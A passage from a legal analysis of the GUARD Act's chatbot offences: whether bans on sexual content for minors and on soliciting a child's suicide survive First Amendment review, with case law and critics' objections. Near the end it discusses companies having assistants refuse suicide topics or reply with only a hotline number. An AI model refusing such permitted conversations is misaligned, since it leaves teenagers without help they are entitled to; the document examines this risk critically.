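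The Supreme Court has let states keep some sexual material from children since 1968, so the sexual-content offense is safe from a First Amendment challenge to the extent that it is limited to that material. The Court has no comparable rule for speech that urges a child to commit suicide, which the other offense covers.

### Whose speech a chatbot's output is

Prosecutors could first argue that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. If a court agreed, the offenses would regulate a product, as brake safety rules do, and Congress would need only a rational reason for them. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to treat Character.AI's output as speech, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes that position.

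A California ruling from August 2026 helps prosecutors a little. TikTok, Meta and YouTube had argued that a state law on personalized feeds for minors burdened their speech and their users', but a federal judge refused to block it (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). He considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). But a feed only selects and arranges what other people have posted, while a chatbot composes new sentences, which look much more like speech.

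Companies would argue that a chatbot's output is their own expression. *Same old playbook, new target*, by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the machine has no rights but that its developer and users do. xAI made a similar claim about developing a model when it sued Colorado over a different AI law, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Developers do make deliberate choices about how their chatbots talk, but in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI tool. Calling the output their own speech would also make it hard for companies to claim in civil cases that it is someone else's information under Section 230.

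The users' right to receive information is a firmer basis for a challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from foreign governments, whether or not those governments had First Amendment rights. The judge in *Garcia* used similar reasoning to let Character.AI assert its users' rights. A lawyer warns in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without some protection for output, the government could forbid chatbots to recognize more than two genders. Few judges would accept that, so most will probably apply the First Amendment to chatbots in some form.

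### What states may keep from children

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island luncheonette owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were legal for adults, but the Court held that a state can apply a stricter obscenity test to what children buy. It asked only whether legislators could rationally believe that the material was harmful to minors.

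New York's law protected only children under 17, and it covered only material that appealed to minors' prurient interest, was patently offensive by adults' standards of what is suitable for minors, and was "utterly without redeeming social importance for minors". Parents could buy the magazines for their children. But the law required a lower mental state than the GUARD Act does, since a seller who merely had reason to look into the contents and the buyer's age could be guilty.

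Congress went further in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18 online or to display "patently offensive" ones where minors could see them. The Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The law did not define "indecent", had no exception for material of serious value and gave parents no say. Unlike New York's law, it also covered 17-year-olds, so a parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could in theory have gone to prison.

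*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) limits *Ginsberg* to sexual material. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter, and the Court applied the demanding test of strict scrutiny. The law failed that test because California's studies showed only a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and similar effects appeared in children who had watched cartoons. The state also had not restricted other violent entertainment.

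The most recent of the four cases favors the government. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny, because minors have no right to see such material and the burden on adults was only incidental. NetChoice calls the ruling narrow because it concerned pornography sites. That distinction is more useful for challenging the bill's ban on companions than for challenging an offense about sexually explicit conversations with children.

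### Where "erotically describes" goes too far

The GUARD Act's sexual offense is narrower than the law in *Reno*. It covers only obscene material and erotic treatment of a short list of sexual acts, not everything indecent. Information about birth control is not erotic, so a parent who sent it to a child, the Court's example in *Reno*, would not commit a crime.

But the offense is broader than *Ginsberg* allows. It does not require the material to be patently offensive for minors, has no exception for serious value, and covers 17-year-olds. The table shows how both standards apply to a 17-year-old user.

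| What the chatbot gives a 17-year-old | Covered by the sexual offense? | Could a state keep it from minors under *Ginsberg*? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of contraception or sexually transmitted infections | No, because it is not erotic | No |
| Help describing past sexual abuse to a counselor | No, for the same reason | No |
| An explicit passage from a serious novel, for an English essay | Possibly | Probably not, because the novel has serious value |
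| A new love scene as explicit as those in popular romance novels | Probably | Doubtful at 17, much likelier at 12 |
| Sexual role-play with the user as a participant | Yes | Probably |
| An obscene picture | Yes | Yes, and the First Amendment does not protect it for adults either |

The offenses are most vulnerable in the two rows on fiction. A bookshop could sell a 17-year-old the novel, but a chatbot company could be guilty if it knew that its product supplied the same passage to minors on request. The Virginia Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in 1988 by holding that a book was not harmful to minors if it had serious value for a legitimate minority of older adolescents, but the GUARD Act does not distinguish between a 17-year-old and an 8-year-old.

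Supporters could reply that the bill targets chatbots that draw children into sexual conversations, and that this is different from reading. *Brown* makes this harder to argue, because California also stressed that video games were interactive, and Scalia rejected that argument. Still, a chatbot, unlike a video game, can describe having sex with a user who has told it she is 13. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown*, warned that new technology might affect children in ways that books do not.

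A court could try to save the offense by reading "erotically" to cover only content that is obscene for minors. The D.C. Circuit similarly narrowed FOSTA to uphold it in *Woodhull*. But judges can narrow a federal law only if its words allow that reading, and in *Reno* the Supreme Court declined to rewrite the Communications Decency Act. The ordinary meaning of "erotically" covers a good deal of serious fiction.

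Even so, a court might not strike down the whole offense in advance. Under *Moody*, it could do so only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The senators had sexual role-play with children in mind, and that probably accounts for many of the conversations the offense covers. Most likely, the offense would survive a general challenge but fail in a particular case about fiction for an older teenager. Congress could avoid that problem by copying the *Ginsberg* test into the bill, as it did in a 1998 law on commercial websites. The courts blocked that law before it took effect, partly because filters seemed less restrictive, but *Paxton* would give a similar law a better chance today.

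### Urging a child to commit suicide

The First Amendment does not protect incitement, but the Supreme Court defines incitement narrowly. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally. It held that the government may punish advocacy only when the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The GUARD Act seems to reflect this test by limiting one part of the offense to "imminent unlawful" violence.

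Suicide and self-injury do not fit the Brandenburg test for incitement to "imminent lawless action", because they are generally not crimes. A companion chatbot might also influence a child over months, and harm that develops that slowly would be unlikely to count as imminent.

The First Amendment exception for solicitation looks more promising, and the committee chose the verb "solicits". A man who asks someone to kill his wife has no First Amendment defense, even if he wants it done next year. But solicitation is unprotected because it seeks a crime. Suicide is generally not a crime, so asking a boy to kill himself generally falls outside the exception. Minnesota's highest court relied on this distinction in *Melchert-Dinkel*.

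*United States v. Hansen* (2023) is the closest Supreme Court precedent on the GUARD Act's wording. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. A federal statute punished anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the country, "knowing or in reckless disregard of the fact" that this was illegal. A literal reading might have covered a grandmother who said she hoped her undocumented family would stay. Justice Barrett's majority opinion avoided that result by reading the two verbs to mean criminal solicitation and facilitation, which require intent to bring about a particular illegal act.

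The sponsors can use *Hansen* to defend the GUARD Act's verbs, since "induces" appears in both laws and "solicits" is even clearer. But the Court also required intent in *Hansen*, even though the statute already contained the phrase "reckless disregard". If a judge read the GUARD Act the same way, the law would be constitutional but almost useless, because prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company wanted children to harm themselves.

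*Hansen* also left open whether Congress can make it a crime to solicit something that is not itself a crime, which is the question that matters most for suicide. Living in the country without permission is often only a civil violation, and Hansen argued that Congress could not criminalize soliciting it. The Court said it did not need to decide, because his overbreadth challenge would fail anyway. Suicide is a harder case for the government, since it is usually not even a civil violation.

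### The case for punishing recklessness

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) may offer the government a better argument. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know, and some of them frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him by proving that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threats of violence.

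Justice Elena Kagan explained that incitement requires intent because it can be very close to political protest, and a lower standard might deter legitimate dissent. Threats don't require intent because they are further from anything the First Amendment exists to protect. The sponsors could argue that this reasoning also applies to a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old to die, since nobody's political views are at stake and a recklessness standard leaves honest companies some room for error.

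One objection to comparing these offenses with threats is that threats were already an unprotected category of speech, and the Court is reluctant to create new ones. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it refused to add violent video games sold to children because there was no long tradition of restricting children's access to depictions of violence. The law has a much longer history of opposing efforts to urge or help someone to commit suicide. *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), which upheld a ban on assisted suicide, described more than 700 years of legal disapproval of suicide and assisting it. But most of that history concerns assistance or people who intended the death, so it gives less support to punishing a company for its software's words.

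A court that found no First Amendment exception would apply strict scrutiny. Saving children's lives is plainly a compelling interest. Evidence would matter more than the bill's own finding to that effect, which concerns AI companions, while the offense covers every chatbot. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, a statement from Senator Hawley's office, includes a warning from RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, that chatbots mimic affection and manipulate children. The parents' testimony describes actual deaths, which is stronger evidence than California had in *Brown*, although no court has yet found that a chatbot caused one of them.

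The harder part would be showing that the offense is narrow enough. It helps that the offense protects only minors, requires a guilty state of mind and omits "encourages", one of the verbs the Minnesota court struck out. In *Carter*, the Massachusetts court thought a conviction for pressuring a vulnerable person into suicide would satisfy strict scrutiny. Challengers would point to less restrictive options, such as the suicide protocols that California and New York require. They could add that the offense doesn't cover people who urge children to kill themselves online, much as California's video game law didn't cover other violent media.

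The suicide provision probably has a better chance of surviving than one might expect for speech outside the established unprotected categories, because it covers so little that anyone would want to protect. It would not reach a play about suicide or a frank answer about assisted dying, since neither solicits the reader's suicide. The sexual offense has stronger precedent behind it but covers more valuable speech. The provisions on homicide and imminent violence are safer than the one on suicide because those acts are crimes, though a defendant could still argue that recklessness is too low a standard. If a court rejected the suicide provision, the severability clause would help the government keep the others.

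### Which version the critics attacked

Six organizations that criticized the bill on First Amendment grounds wrote wholly or partly about the introduced text, so their arguments need checking against the version the committee approved. Two free-market think tanks published their critiques before the vote, R Street in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* and the Competitive Enterprise Institute in *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition*. Both pieces rely on lawyers at TechFreedom, a technology policy group. *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (RealClearWire, 2026), by John Coleman of FIRE, appeared eight days after the vote but still describes the verbs and $100,000 fine from the introduced text.

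The sponsors' public statements are mostly about the harm to children. The table gives the strongest replies that the reported text supports, whether or not a senator has made them.

| Critic | Version addressed | Objection | Best reply concerning the crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Both | Vague definitions and large fines will make companies censor topics or block minors | In its article on the reported text, the definition it calls unclear is that of an AI companion, which neither offense uses |
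| NetChoice | Introduced | The penalties depend on how expressive an AI is, not on unlawful activity | The reported offenses do not depend on tone or emotional connection |
| R Street, citing TechFreedom's Andy Jung | Introduced | The bill is not content neutral, and there are less restrictive ways to protect minors | Jung is mainly attacking the limits on access, and the offenses do not require a company to exclude anyone |
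| Competitive Enterprise Institute, quoting TechFreedom's Corbin Barthold | Introduced; Barthold wrote about several similar bills | Keeping minors from intimate or persuasive conversation triggers strict scrutiny, which such bills fail | The offenses allow such conversation unless it becomes sexually explicit or solicits serious harm |
| Reason Foundation | Introduced | The crimes punish design choices that create a possibility of harm, under a vague standard and with no safe harbor | The committee removed "design, develop" and "poses a risk" |
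| FIRE's Coleman, in RealClearWire | Introduced wording, after the vote | Punishing chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" protected speech intrudes on developers' editorial judgment | The committee replaced both verbs |

The amendment answers several of these objections well. A developer no longer commits a crime by building a chatbot that might go wrong, and a chatbot that discusses suicide sympathetically is probably no longer "promoting" it. But the bill still has no safe harbor for a company that tests its product carefully. The sexual offense still restricts speech because of its content, even if *Ginsberg* permits much of that. Large fines may still make companies too cautious.

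Neither of the GUARD Act's crimes requires an age check, so they could survive even if the Act's age-verification rules did not. Critics write more about age verification than about the crimes, and courts are divided on it. In June 2026 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media (Calvert, *Another Parental-Consent Statute, Another Injunction*, 2026). But in March the Ninth Circuit had ruled that NetChoice was unlikely to defeat California's age-estimation requirement on the evidence so far (Bloomberg Government, *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed*, 2026). In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio, which NetChoice's letter to the senators had listed among its victories. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute that ruling to a "moral panic".

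### Vague words

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide for themselves. Courts are stricter when the law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what is prohibited tend to avoid lawful speech too.

After *Woodhull*, a vagueness challenge to "reckless disregard" would probably fail, and "solicits" is an old legal term. "Erotically" is less familiar in criminal law, but the offense ties it to a list of specific acts, which makes it clearer than "indecent" was in *Reno*. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court said that close cases do not make a law vague if the fact to be proved is clear. A judge who objected to the word would more likely find it too broad than too vague.

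Recent rulings on social media suggest that the committee was wise to change the verbs in the violence offense. Texas had required platforms to keep known minors from seeing content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A trial judge found that rule vague and too broad. In July 2026, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026), the Fifth Circuit kept the rule blocked, but only because it conflicted with Section 230, and did not decide the constitutional questions. Section 230 would not bar a federal crime, so a court would have to answer those questions.

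In April 2026, a judge blocked an Arkansas law partly because its strict liability for practices that cause addictive behavior in minors was probably too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026). The GUARD Act's mental-state requirement avoids that defect, but a law with such a requirement can still be unconstitutional if it restricts too much protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that four months earlier, a judge blocked another Arkansas law that applied to features platforms *know* can harm users, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech.

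### Whether companies would refuse to discuss suicide

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers strictly liable for having obscene books in their shops. The Court reasoned that booksellers, who cannot read everything, would stock only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose many lawful books too. A chatbot company likewise cannot read every conversation.

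The GUARD Act requires a guilty state of mind, which the Los Angeles ordinance did not. But how much this requirement protects speech depends on how courts treat error rates. If a known error rate counts as knowledge, a company's safest response would be to end any conversation in which a minor mentions suicide. If prosecutors have to prove that the company disregarded a serious and unjustifiable risk, it can let its chatbot continue those conversations and try to make sure it handles them well. Concern about protected speech is therefore a good reason for a court to prefer the second reading.

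In an article on the bill as introduced, the EFF predicted that companies would censor whole topics, exclude everyone under 18 or monitor users closely. Among the plaintiffs in the Texas case, a student group wanted to post about bullying, sexual assault and suicide, a man wanted teenagers to see his Instagram posts about living with bipolar disorder, and a 16-year-old feared losing songs that mention suicide. A chatbot designed to avoid such topics could refuse to help with any of these, or with a school essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

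The supporters' most direct answer comes from Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and a lead sponsor. She told the committee that machines able to solve some of the most complex problems can also avoid inducing self-harm, and that companies "could put up those guardrails" (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). SAFE-Teen partly supports her, since one added instruction made the chatbots much safer. But they still missed indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time, so a company cannot simply eliminate the problem. Coleman is right that developers cannot perfectly control every output, but the offenses do not require perfection, so developers will not necessarily have to filter everything close to what the bill prohibits.

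Lawyers may still advise developers to have their assistants answer any mention of suicide with only a hotline number, and the bill does nothing to discourage this. A safe harbor for companies that follow good clinical practice would discourage it and also make the offense easier to defend as narrowly drawn.

Teenagers harmed by this caution might struggle to challenge the law themselves. In the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit held that the students and other users could not sue over the filtering rule, because the state regulated the platforms and the users' injury depended on how the platforms reacted. Companies and their trade groups could sue, but a company that is content to drop the topic has little reason to.

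### The nearest ruling in 2026

As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have decided a First Amendment challenge to a state law on companion chatbots, including New Hampshire's. That law took effect in January and still uses "encourage", one of the verbs the Senate committee dropped from the GUARD Act.

The closest case concerns a Minnesota law that bans "nudification", the use of AI to create fake nude images of real people. xAI, whose chatbot Grok can generate images, sued a few days before the law took effect on August 1. *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) described the suit as a potential test of how far states can regulate AI. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney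 General's Office, 2026). He ruled that xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm that an injunction requires (*xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, MLex, 2026), and he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

xAI's arguments are a useful preview. It complains that the law requires no guilty state of mind and no distribution of the image, and has no exceptions for consent, for artistic or educational value, or for companies that police misuse. In Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees and points out that Minnesota's highest court upheld an earlier law on sharing intimate images because it had many of these limits. Kathryn Tewson, a legal expert he quotes, thinks Grok would break the new law by putting her in a bikini at her own request. The GUARD Act does better on some of these points, since it requires a mental state and its sexual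 offense covers only what a chatbot gives to minors. But it too lacks an exception for works of value and any protection for companies that try to prevent misuse.

The Minnesota case also shows how quickly a company may change its product. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered Grok in the state once the law took effect, before the September ruling. The legislature presumably wanted some of that change, but if xAI is right about the law's breadth, Grok may also have stopped producing some lawful images.

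xAI's timing hurt it. The governor had signed the law in May, and the judge counted the delay of almost three months against the company's claim of urgent harm. A company that wanted to stop the GUARD Act's offenses before they took effect would be wise to sue in the first few weeks of the 180 days.
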